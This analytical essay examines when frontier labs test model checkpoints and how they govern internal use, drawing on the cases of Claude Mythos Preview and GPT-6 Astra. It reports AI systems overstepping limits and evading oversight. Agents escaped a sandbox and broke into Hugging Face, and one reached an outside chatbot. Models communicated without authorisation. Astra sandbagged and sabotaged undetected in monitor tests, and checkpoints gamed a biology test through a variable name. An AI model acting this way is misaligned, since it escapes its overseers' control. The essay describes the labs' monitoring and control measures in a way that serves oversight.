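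Anthropic's rules on internal models also leave out misuse. They cover models that could pose far greater risks by automating research or by being misaligned in a high-stakes setting. At a minimum, they include any model Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic would not need to publish a separate analysis of an internal model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it released that model. The policy's table of thresholds has no entry for hacking, although the company can choose to assess other dangers.

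The reporting schedule also leaves a gap. A report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. If staff began using a model the day after the first report's cut-off, the model could take about seven months to appear in a report. Anthropic must publish sooner if it determines that the model is much riskier than those it has already analysed. It must also discuss whether its past decisions to use such models between reports still seem reasonable.

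### Where a staff finding could count

Of the labs' frameworks, OpenAI's gives the most grounds for an employee's informal finding to start formal testing. A small update comes under the rules if it brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and an engineer who tries the update may be the first to notice one. If it is unclear whether a model comes under the rules, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The group bases its determinations on "the totality of available evidence", which could include a staff finding that has been logged and reproduced. But nobody has to collect such findings or send them to the group.

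At Google, an observation could help trigger an alert, which warns that a model may soon reach a Critical Capability Level, because alerts "may draw on evaluation results, expert assessments, and other sources of information". An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, but Google DeepMind may respond by moving the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the Critical Capability Level. For automated research, it may also consider how much AI has sped up the company's own work, so researchers' everyday experience could matter.

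Google's public framework does not name who decides when to start formal testing, so an employee reading it would not know whom to tell. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

Anthropic can include "other evidence" besides evaluations in its risk reports, which is how staff impressions came to influence its decisions about Mythos Preview. At least 200 employees see each report in full, so some could point out that it omits something they found, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have approved it by then.

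Anthropic and OpenAI let staff report suspected violations of their frameworks. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, protects staff from retaliation for making them, and updates its board every quarter. In 2026, it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. If a model can suddenly do something dangerous, that is not itself a violation, so an employee could use these channels only by arguing that the company should already have acted on the ability.

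OpenAI sets a deadline for responding to automated security alerts. Its software monitors models during reinforcement learning and in tests that involve tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This deadline doesn't apply when an employee sees a model do something dangerous on request.

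### From an ability to a determination

A checkpoint has an ability before anyone notices it, and someone notices it before the lab makes a determination about it. Much of the confusion about when a lab "knew" something comes from treating these three moments as one.

Suppose a lab's staff are already using a model, and on 1 March further training makes it able to do most of a research team's work. An engineer notices on 10 March. On 20 April, after tests and meetings, the lab determines that the model poses a much greater risk than its predecessors. Under Anthropic's rule for internal models, the lab would then have 30 days, until 20 May, to publish its analysis. The analysis could therefore come out 80 days after the ability appeared, because the rule sets no limit on the time before the determination.

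A lab can't easily tell exactly when an ability appeared. It can run a new test on its saved checkpoints and find the earliest one that passes, but this only identifies the first checkpoint at which a particular method worked. Better elicitation might reveal the ability in an even earlier checkpoint, and a score can fall and recover between checkpoints, as it did with OLMo 3.

A lab can establish much more easily when someone noticed an ability if staff record what they find. Without a record, staff may later remember only the formal test. Several people might also have noticed part of the ability at different times, without any of them realising how serious it was.

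The lab chooses when to make a determination. Delaying it postpones the duties that follow, so a lab under commercial pressure has a reason to ask for one more test. A lab may also delay in good faith because the first results are confusing. OpenAI partly deals with this by promising to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal determination.

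The compute rules required a test once a model had grown enough that it could have new abilities, whether or not anyone had seen any. Release-based rules also don't depend on staff noticing a new ability, but they set the test date by the release, regardless of when the ability appeared.

### When a lab "cannot rule out" an ability

A lab can ask whether the evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold, or whether the evidence is good enough to rule that out. Much weaker evidence can matter under the second standard, because it only has to cast doubt on whether the model is below the threshold.

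Suppose a lab thinks there is a 4% chance that a checkpoint has reached a threshold. An employee then gets a result that is four times as likely if the checkpoint has reached it as if it hasn't. The odds rise from 4:96 to 16:96, a probability of about 14%. The lab would now have to act if its rule is to act unless the probability is below 5%, but not if its rule is to act only when the probability passes 50%. The numbers are invented, but they show how one informal finding could change a decision even if it is far from proof.

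OpenAI used this standard in August 2026 for the model that became GPT-6 Astra, although the phrase does not appear in its framework's rules on determinations. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model met the Critical threshold, so it tightened security while testing continued. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence, it would have tightened security later.

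Under Google's framework, a model reaches the threshold for stealth and situational awareness if it can understand its surroundings and avoid basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control. Reaching this threshold leads to regular reviews of the risk, including the risk from internal use.

Anthropic's current thresholds require different levels of evidence. The threshold for misaligned models is met if serious sabotage is "plausible", while the one for automated research applies only once Anthropic determines that the model has reached it. Its 2024 policy was stricter in this respect, because it required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from every threshold.

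In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the automated research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and more subjective. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the threshold. This was a sensible response to doubt, since Anthropic could take the extra precaution without first resolving that question.

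Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would apply to nearly every capable model, because no number of failed attempts proves that an ability is absent. A lab has to decide how unlikely an ability must be before it counts as ruled out, and none of the three frameworks gives a figure. The lab also needs evidence that distinguishes a tiny chance from a substantial one, and Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 could not provide it. If a lab says of every new model that it cannot rule out some ability, people will probably stop paying attention.

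### Outside advice on timing

Britain's AI Security Institute suggests testing throughout a system's life, when the risk may have risen. It recommends testing when a model outperforms the best existing models on general benchmarks, including during training. It also recommends testing after a significant change to a released system, such as a new tool, and after an outside advance, such as better software for running agents.

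None of the labs promises a full evaluation whenever a checkpoint overtakes the best existing model. Google's checks after post-training come closest. OpenAI explicitly covers major changes to released systems and promises to reassess its evaluations when elicitation methods improve. Anthropic would eventually pick up an outside advance through its regular reports, but possibly months late.

The Frontier Model Forum lists more factors for labs to consider when planning tests, including how dangerous the area is, how much larger the next model will be, and whether the lab could reverse a deployment. The last factor is a good reason to test early before publishing a model's weights, which nobody can take back. It gives less reason to test every checkpoint on a lab's own servers, because the lab can withdraw one within minutes. But withdrawing a checkpoint doesn't undo what it has already done,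 and an agent with access to company systems can do a lot in a day.

The forum and the AI Security Institute both recommend starting with less intensive tests and moving to more intensive ones if the results are worrying. The forum describes comparing a new model with older ones on benchmarks, then testing whether it can overcome specific obstacles to an attack, then simulating much of the attack. At the institute, a surprising result in a quick automated test leads to more intensive testing. The institute warns that if the early tests miss something, the later ones won't be run. Something staff notice could prompt the more intensive tests even when the automated ones have found nothing.

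The forum notes that developers may test outside their required schedule. The frameworks therefore allow a lab to follow up an employee's hunch right away, but don't require it to.

### Fixed and discretionary triggers

The best argument for a fixed trigger is that a manager can't easily explain it away. If a test is due at four times the effective compute, it is due even if the launch is next week and everyone feels confident. Evaluators can book experts and computing power in advance, and others can tell whether the company kept its promise. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, which it could report only because the tests had a deadline. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI was wrong to judge that a model had no "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold.

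A fixed trigger guarantees that a test happens, but the same episode shows that a deadline can make the test worse, and a poor test may wrongly reassure people. Anthropic used the three extra days to improve its elicitation, yet some of its evaluations still lacked basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic found that testing every three months had left its teams less time to improve their methods, and it lengthened the interval to six months partly to avoid rushed work.

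A lab could also stay just under a fixed trigger by releasing a model at 3.9 units instead of 4, or by estimating its algorithmic progress a little low. And a rule based on compute or dates wouldn't start formal testing when an employee finds a dangerous ability two weeks after the last evaluation.

A discretionary trigger lets the lab respond the same day and focus on the checkpoint and the ability that caused the worry. It also spares evaluators from running months of biology studies on a model that barely differs from the last one. Its weakness is that the people who decide whether an increase is "significant" or "material" work for a company that loses time and money if they say yes. They will often be honest, but outsiders have little way to check whether they are.

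A lab could combine fixed triggers with staff judgment. It could set a maximum interval between full evaluations, measured in both compute and time, and allow its safety staff to start one earlier for any reason. It could also require the evaluation team to test a checkpoint within a set number of days once a second person had reproduced a surprising result in an area that the framework covers. Someone would still have to judge what counts as surprising, but a manager with a release date could no longer postpone the test.

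## What was known when about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published an assessment of its risks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached its highest threshold for hacking. Both companies published enough dated documents to show fairly well when they took the actions their frameworks required, but much less about what employees had noticed before then.

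### Mythos Preview from training to announcement

Anthropic does not give the date when it first suspected that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. The early signs came during training and led to the 24-hour alignment review. After the review, Anthropic opened the first early version to its staff on 24 February 2026.

On the same day, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect, and the company published the first of the regular risk reports that the policy requires. The table shows what changed over the next six weeks.

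| Date in 2026 | What staff could use | What Anthropic had tested | What its policy required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | No wide access. A small group tried an early version during the review. | General abilities, in some form, and alignment | Version 2.2: adequate safeguards before training or deploying a model that could cause a catastrophe |
| 24 February | An early version, for everyday work | The same | Version 3.0: a risk report on all public models and some internal ones |
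| March | The early version and later ones. Some outside partners also had access. | Not stated by date | A published discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model was in scope |
| 2 April | The same | Not stated by date | Version 3.1: slightly different wording on which internal models count |
| 7 April | The final version | Biology, automated research, hacking and alignment | A discussion of how the model changed the last risk report, which Anthropic published that day |

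The third column has gaps because Anthropic published nearly all its results together on 7 April. An outsider can't tell which tests Anthropic had finished by, say, 10 March, when staff had been using the model for two weeks.

By April, Anthropic staff were using Claude Mythos Preview extensively. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, they used it for research, training other models, and work on security and safeguards. Some of this work had little human supervision. The model had access to computing resources but no permission to manage who could access what.

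Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing the model. It discovered some of them late, and they could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. The company judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same standard of work would be inadequate for a much more capable one. Its knowledge of the model was therefore still unreliable shortly before the announcement, and must have been weaker in February.

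The most important decision was Anthropic's choice not to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. The company made it largely because of the model's hacking skills, for which the policy has no threshold. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the system card that the policy did not require this decision. It released a safer version in June.

### Whether the February risk report should have covered the model

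Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, noticed that the risk report and the internal launch fell on the same day. They asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview.

Under the scope clause in version 3.0 of the policy, a report had to cover "all publicly deployed models at the time of its publication", as well as any internal model that, in Anthropic's own determination, could add significant risks to those from its public models. A footnote limited these significant risks to the ones covered by the policy's thresholds, which concern biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Any internal model that Anthropic was deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualified automatically.

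The report left the model out. METR points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report makes claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

The argument for including Mythos Preview is that Anthropic already had reason to worry. It had just held its first review to make sure that a model would not damage the company's internal systems, a danger close to the policy's threshold for sabotage. In April, Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

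However, the clause applied only once Anthropic had made a determination, and on 24 February it had little evidence on which to base one. The review had found no coherent misaligned goals, and most of the worrying behaviour appeared later, in everyday use. The security specialists noticed within hours that the model was different, but the policy has no threshold for hacking, so even an immediate report from them would have mattered only as evidence that the model was better equipped for sabotage.

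Some readers suspected that Anthropic arranged the dates to keep the model out of the report. This is not very convincing, because the company could have avoided the question by waiting one more day to give staff access to the model.

The wording alone probably did not require Anthropic to include Mythos Preview, but the same clause let it include extra models voluntarily without taking on further duties. Anthropic could have added a paragraph explaining that staff were about to start using a model that looked much stronger than Opus 4.6, and without it the report was out of date on the day it appeared.

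Anthropic does not seem to have answered the question publicly, but it has since changed the rules. Under version 3.1, it compares internal models with those in an earlier risk report instead of with public models. This would have made no difference in February, because Opus 4.6 was both public and in the report. Anthropic's policy updates page notes that version 3.3, from May, refined its approach to updates between reports. The current version allows a cut-off of up to 30 days before publication, so a model that staff first used on publication day could clearly wait for the next report or a separate update.

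Anthropic's second risk report, in August, discussed internal models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), one of them, Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and Anthropic did not plan to release it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He was initially sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose. He also considers the latest report's cut-off date of 15 July, about a month before publication, a long time ago by the field's current standards.

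### Whether Anthropic published its analysis late

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, examines two other duties in version 3.0. One was to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model was in scope. If Anthropic determined this on 24 February, the discussion was due by 26 March and Anthropic published it 12 days late. If it made the determination on 8 March or later, or never made it, the discussion was not late. Anthropic has not published a date for the determination.

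It is also unclear whether the model was in scope. A risk that is "very low, but higher" than before might not be significant in absolute terms, even if the increase is. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that there was a strong case that Anthropic should have treated the model as in scope. The author was less sure, and mainly objected that the policy set no deadline for deciding. Because the sabotage threshold is largely about models inside AI companies, the author wants Anthropic to decide whether a model is in scope before giving staff access to it.

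In the post, Claude quotes Anthropic as admitting that it did not know how risky the model was when it first deployed the model internally. The quotation needs checking against the original because a language model supplied it. If the quotation is accurate, it helps Anthropic on the 30-day rule, since the company could hardly have made a determination about a risk it did not know of. But it also means that Anthropic gave its staff a powerful model without understanding its risks.

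The second duty arose when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model it considered significantly more capable than those in the last report. On 7 April, it announced that launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft had access, along with more than 40 other organisations. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks. The author thinks this earlier access probably triggered the duty, so Anthropic should have published its discussion then.

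The policy does not define public deployment. One commenter argued that the term naturally means that members of the public can use the model, which they couldn't even in April. But Anthropic cited this duty in the system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion. If giving the 40 organisations access counted as public deployment, it is hard to see why giving it to the launch partners did not, especially as their software runs on so many of the world's computers. The commenter suggested, more simply, that Anthropic may have copied the passage from an earlier card or written it when it still planned a general release.

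The complaint about the partners is stronger than the one about the 30 days because it does not depend on a determination that only Anthropic knows about. Neither proves that the delay caused harm, but they show that a lab can follow a plausible reading of its own policy while outsiders learn about a dangerous model weeks after staff and selected companies start using it.

### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's first pauses

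In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking skills and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. It says the safeguards would have prevented the break-in and that Astra was not involved.

The incident still affected Astra because OpenAI changed how it ran its research. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume.

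On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, and notes that OpenAI's framework required a pause once a model reached the Critical threshold.

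The framework probably did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so if it was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, before OpenAI formally concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might be Critical. Early test results could still have contributed to the decision to pause. OpenAI later said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, although it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

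A remark by Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, supports the earlier date. At Black Hat, a security conference held in the first week of August, he said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported the remark on 7 August.

### Astra from the first warning to release

OpenAI published its warning within a day of reaching its conclusion. It said it based the warning on evaluations "over the past few days" and on expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

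| Date in 2026 | What staff could use | What OpenAI had tested | What its framework required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | Not stated, though some internal work already involved Astra | Not stated | Tests before release, or earlier if forecasts justified them |
| 7 August | Astra only for work that met the new security requirements | Several days of evaluations, with expert assessments | Safeguards during development if the model reached Critical |
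| 18 August | The same. Many kinds of work were still on hold. | Further tests in progress | The same |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. | Not stated by date | The same |
| 1 September | Not stated | Enough to confirm the Critical rating | Safeguards during development and before release |
| 3 September | Public release, with limited access to advanced hacking skills | The results in the system card | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |

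Some training and evaluation work on Astra continued during the pause in early August because it already met the new requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of other workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety work to the new systems first. It had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones.

The first warning contained no test scores. OpenAI described its evidence on 1 September, when it confirmed the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found two more flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

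Experts also gave Astra harder targets. It built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file, and then ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is much stronger evidence than a few days of preliminary tests. But some of it probably did not exist on 7 August, since the newer V8 test's name gives its period as June to August. OpenAI was right to act before it had finished collecting evidence, because even its confirmed rating came only two days before the release.

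### What OpenAI's staff had noticed before August

No public document shows what staff had noticed about Astra's hacking skills before the tests in early August. An engineer might have seen the model write an exploit in June and told nobody, or reported it and prompted the tests. Perhaps nobody had asked the model to write one before the tests.

The "expert assessments" that OpenAI cited on 7 August might have included free exploration of the model, but OpenAI does not say who made them or when. On 18 August, it listed preliminary evidence about Astra among the developments of the past several weeks. This timeframe could mean that suspicions began in July, or it could loosely describe the previous 12 days.

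OpenAI must have given some internal systems or staff access to Astra before the warning, because otherwise it would have had no work to pause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mentions a problem with a biology test that the company noticed in transcripts from interim checkpoints. The models had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some checkpoints inferred that there was only one from a variable name containing "single_true". The card doesn't give a date for this, and the problem is not evidence that anyone had informally tested Astra's hacking skills.

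There is better evidence of a missed warning before the Hugging Face break-in. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar cites OpenAI's report on the incident. By his account, an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated it as significant. The break-in came more than a month later.

That team noticed a behaviour rather than a new ability, in a model other than Astra. It is still a clear example of a case where staff saw something important before an incident, but this did not trigger a response.

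Casar similarly asked Anthropic whether anyone at the company, or at Irregular, which was also involved in its evaluations, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. He complained that Anthropic's reply to his first letter had not addressed this.

### Whether the labs acted in time

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before wide internal use, although version 3.0 of its policy did not require that review. The policy mattered mainly in April, when Anthropic published its analysis. OpenAI's framework mattered more during development, because it led the company to restrict work on Astra.

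It is less clear whether OpenAI did this before wide internal use. The company introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and a restricted first period before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent. This suggests that the framework affected at least Astra's use as a coding agent before that use became common. But OpenAI does not say how many people already had access to Astra on 6 August, or for how long.

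In its *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic used informal evidence from early internal use, including behaviour that the 24-hour review had missed, alongside planned tests and reviews of training data. OpenAI has not said that any informal finding contributed to its decision on Astra.

The favourable view is that both companies found the danger while they could still control the model. OpenAI restricted Astra on preliminary evidence and accepted the burdens of doing so, including delays to its research. Its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public, although its policy did not require this, and fixed some of the problems staff had run into. It learned about the model partly through the 42 days of internal use, so it could not have published the same analysis in February.

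The critical view is that staff and internal systems were already using these models before the companies understood them. OpenAI warned about Astra less than a month before releasing it, based on tests only a few days old. Its earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. A dangerous ability could have existed for weeks before the tests found it. At Anthropic, early versions of Mythos Preview acted recklessly on real systems, which is a more concrete reason for concern than anything known about Astra before August.

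The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before deployment remain necessary but can't be the main form of control. It favours deploying a model in stages, watching it as it works, and repeatedly deciding whether it may continue. This approach fits the evidence well, since a longer review might still have missed Mythos Preview's rare reckless actions, but it works only if someone is watching closely. Mowshowitz points out that in one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company discovered this only in a review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

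Anthropic also disagrees with OpenAI about whether pauses are necessary. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic thinks its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause. Its experience with early versions of Mythos Preview is a reason to doubt this, although Anthropic has since changed its training and monitoring.

The critical view of internal use is better supported for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic itself documented the incidents. There is too little evidence to decide whether it holds for Astra. OpenAI could largely resolve this by publishing the dates of staff's first access to the model and of its first hacking evaluation.

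## Who may use a checkpoint before it has been tested

Testing a checkpoint requires running it, which can do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a planned test of their hacking skills, so letting only evaluators use a new checkpoint would not have prevented the attack. A lab has to decide both who may run a model and what the model can access while it runs.

A model's access to systems often matters more than its number of users. An employee using a chat window gets back text, which does no damage until a person acts on it, but a coding agent with access to company systems can change them itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of what a misaligned model might do inside a lab: start running without the company's permission, or tamper with the training of its successor. Both could happen long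 before release, and a test of the final checkpoint would then come too late to prevent them.

But strict limits on access also mean the lab learns less, because a handful of approved testers won't try as many different things as the whole staff would.

### Whether prompting counts as internal deployment

Suppose six researchers load a checkpoint from the middle of post-training onto isolated machines and spend an afternoon prompting it. Whether a rule on internal deployment applies to them depends on how the rule defines "internal deployment".

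Under Stix and colleagues' broad definition, it probably does, because the lab has made the model available for use within the company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it. The six researchers are not doing a real-world task, and they could reasonably describe their afternoon as checking how training is going.

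OpenAI now defines internal deployment in a way that excludes the six researchers. In its November document on managing risk, use in an isolated environment is part of the research stage, and internal deployment begins when employees use a model for real work outside that environment. OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. If the six researchers discovered that the checkpoint was good at designing pathogens, the risk would not come from circumventing oversight, so the framework would not cover it. Anthropic's rule on internal models would not apply either, since it concerns automated research and misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

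OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would still require safeguards if the checkpoint reached the Critical threshold, but only once someone had found the ability.

A lab has good reason not to count casual prompting as deployment. If it did, a researcher would need a safety review to check whether last night's training run had gone wrong. But access tends to grow. Six users might become 60, and someone might connect the checkpoint to a code repository, without anyone being able to say when research became deployment. A lab could avoid this by defining the boundary in terms its software can measure, such as the number of accounts with access, the tools available to the model, and whether its output goes into real work.

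### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic reviewed the alignment of Mythos Preview to check that the model would not damage the company's systems once many employees could use it. The review relied on a small group of testers and on automated tests, and Anthropic says it missed the most worrying behaviour.

If a model tries to get around a restriction in one response out of 10,000, testers who examine 2,000 responses have only an 18% chance of seeing an attempt. For a 95% chance, they would need to examine about 30,000. A lab can generate that many in a day by running copies of the model in parallel, so time was probably not the main obstacle. The attempts tended to occur in long working sessions, so even a week of tests with short answers could have missed them.

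A short review is better at ruling out frequent misbehaviour. If testers see none in 2,000 responses that resemble real use, the true rate is probably below about 0.15%. That would be reassuring for a trial with ten users, but much less so for a whole company. If staff generated a million responses a week, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 incidents a week. No single review can justify going straight from a few testers to everyone, so a lab should widen access in steps and look at the records after each one.

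### OpenAI's conditions for using Astra

OpenAI took this more gradual approach with Astra. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, which OpenAI then restricted for an initial period. The system card doesn't give the length of that period, so it's hard to say how much caution it involved.

The company also encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened control over who could open them. This makes a stolen copy harder to use, and should stop a curious employee from loading a checkpoint just because the file is on a shared server.

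OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools. According to its August description of the system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and reasoning over the whole task. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a detection.

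OpenAI's monitoring requirements left a gap because they covered only use with tools. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it extended this to any other use with tools. Neither requirement covered a researcher who typed questions to an Astra checkpoint with no tools connected. This is how people usually picture informal probing, and it carries the least risk of misaligned actions, but a researcher may not need tools to discover that a model can explain how to make a toxin.

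Monitoring also has to work on a model that may try to evade it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The blocking evaluation and the monitoring are therefore useful together, but a model good enough at evading detection could get past both.

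### Running models with the safeguards off

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a broader criticism from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Chan said that models inside the labs have not necessarily had much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that switching off safeguards against hacking and doing too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, although he did not name any incident. He also doubted that the labs' published evaluations represent the settings in which the labs use their models.

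The labs' own statements support part of this. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has acknowledged much the same about the tests in which Claude models broke into three companies' systems: the models had neither the monitoring nor the classifiers that protect its released products. (A classifier here is software that screens requests and outputs for dangerous content.)

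Testers have a good reason to switch off refusals and classifiers when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model that declines to answer will look weaker than it is. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which need not lower a model's score and is especially needed when the usual safeguards are off. Chan's criticism is therefore stronger on monitoring and isolation than on safeguards in general.

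The incidents don't show how often ordinary employees use models without safeguards, because both labs were describing tests. But Chan is a critic with ties to the industry. The day before the briefing, he published a paper on automated AI research with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

### Different safeguards at each stage

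OpenAI's November document partly addresses Chan's point. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment, according to a detailed Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. If monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, the system stops the work automatically.

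An escape on 20 September shows why OpenAI wants more than one barrier. An agent doing a training task that involved search sent a question to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it.

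Internal deployment greatly increases risk because the model can now reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests check for specific failures, such as evading a security restriction, while others replay records of employees' work with Codex. OpenAI also applies the same kind of classifiers against hacking and biological weapons that it uses for the public. By default, another system must review risky actions when employees use Codex.

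OpenAI's safeguards for ordinary staff use now go beyond those in Google DeepMind's framework, which does not require deployment safeguards against misuse when a model stays inside the company. OpenAI also reports that it monitors all use of frontier models during research and internal deployment, but elsewhere in the same account it claims complete coverage only for internal use with tools. If the wider claim is right, the monitoring also covers employees who only type questions. OpenAI still monitors mainly for misbehaviour by the model.

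### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, and in September OpenAI proposed something similar for training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the training team writes its case for the run, covering alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research,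 the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

The individual veto is the strongest part of this, because the others can't outvote the head of safety. OpenAI also wants senior leaders' performance reviews to cover their responsibility for safety. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run must pause automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

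Written dissent works only if people feel free to disagree. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, says that the company's dismissal of the three has made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and its writers acknowledge that other versions are circulating. Even so, a lab that relies on dissent reports should guarantee in writing that nobody will lose their job over one.

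### Whether these checks would catch a new ability

Nearly all of these checks look for behaviour that a model's users or developers did not want. But a new ability can appear without any misbehaviour, as it did when Anthropic's engineers asked Mythos Preview for an exploit and got one.

The table applies each check to one situation, in which an engineer tries a checkpoint and notices that it has become very good at a dangerous task. The model has broken no rule.

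| Check | What it looks for | What it does with the engineer's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 24-hour review | Misaligned behaviour before wide use | Nothing, unless the engineer is one of the testers |
| Astra's blocking evaluation | Misaligned behaviour in set tests | Nothing |
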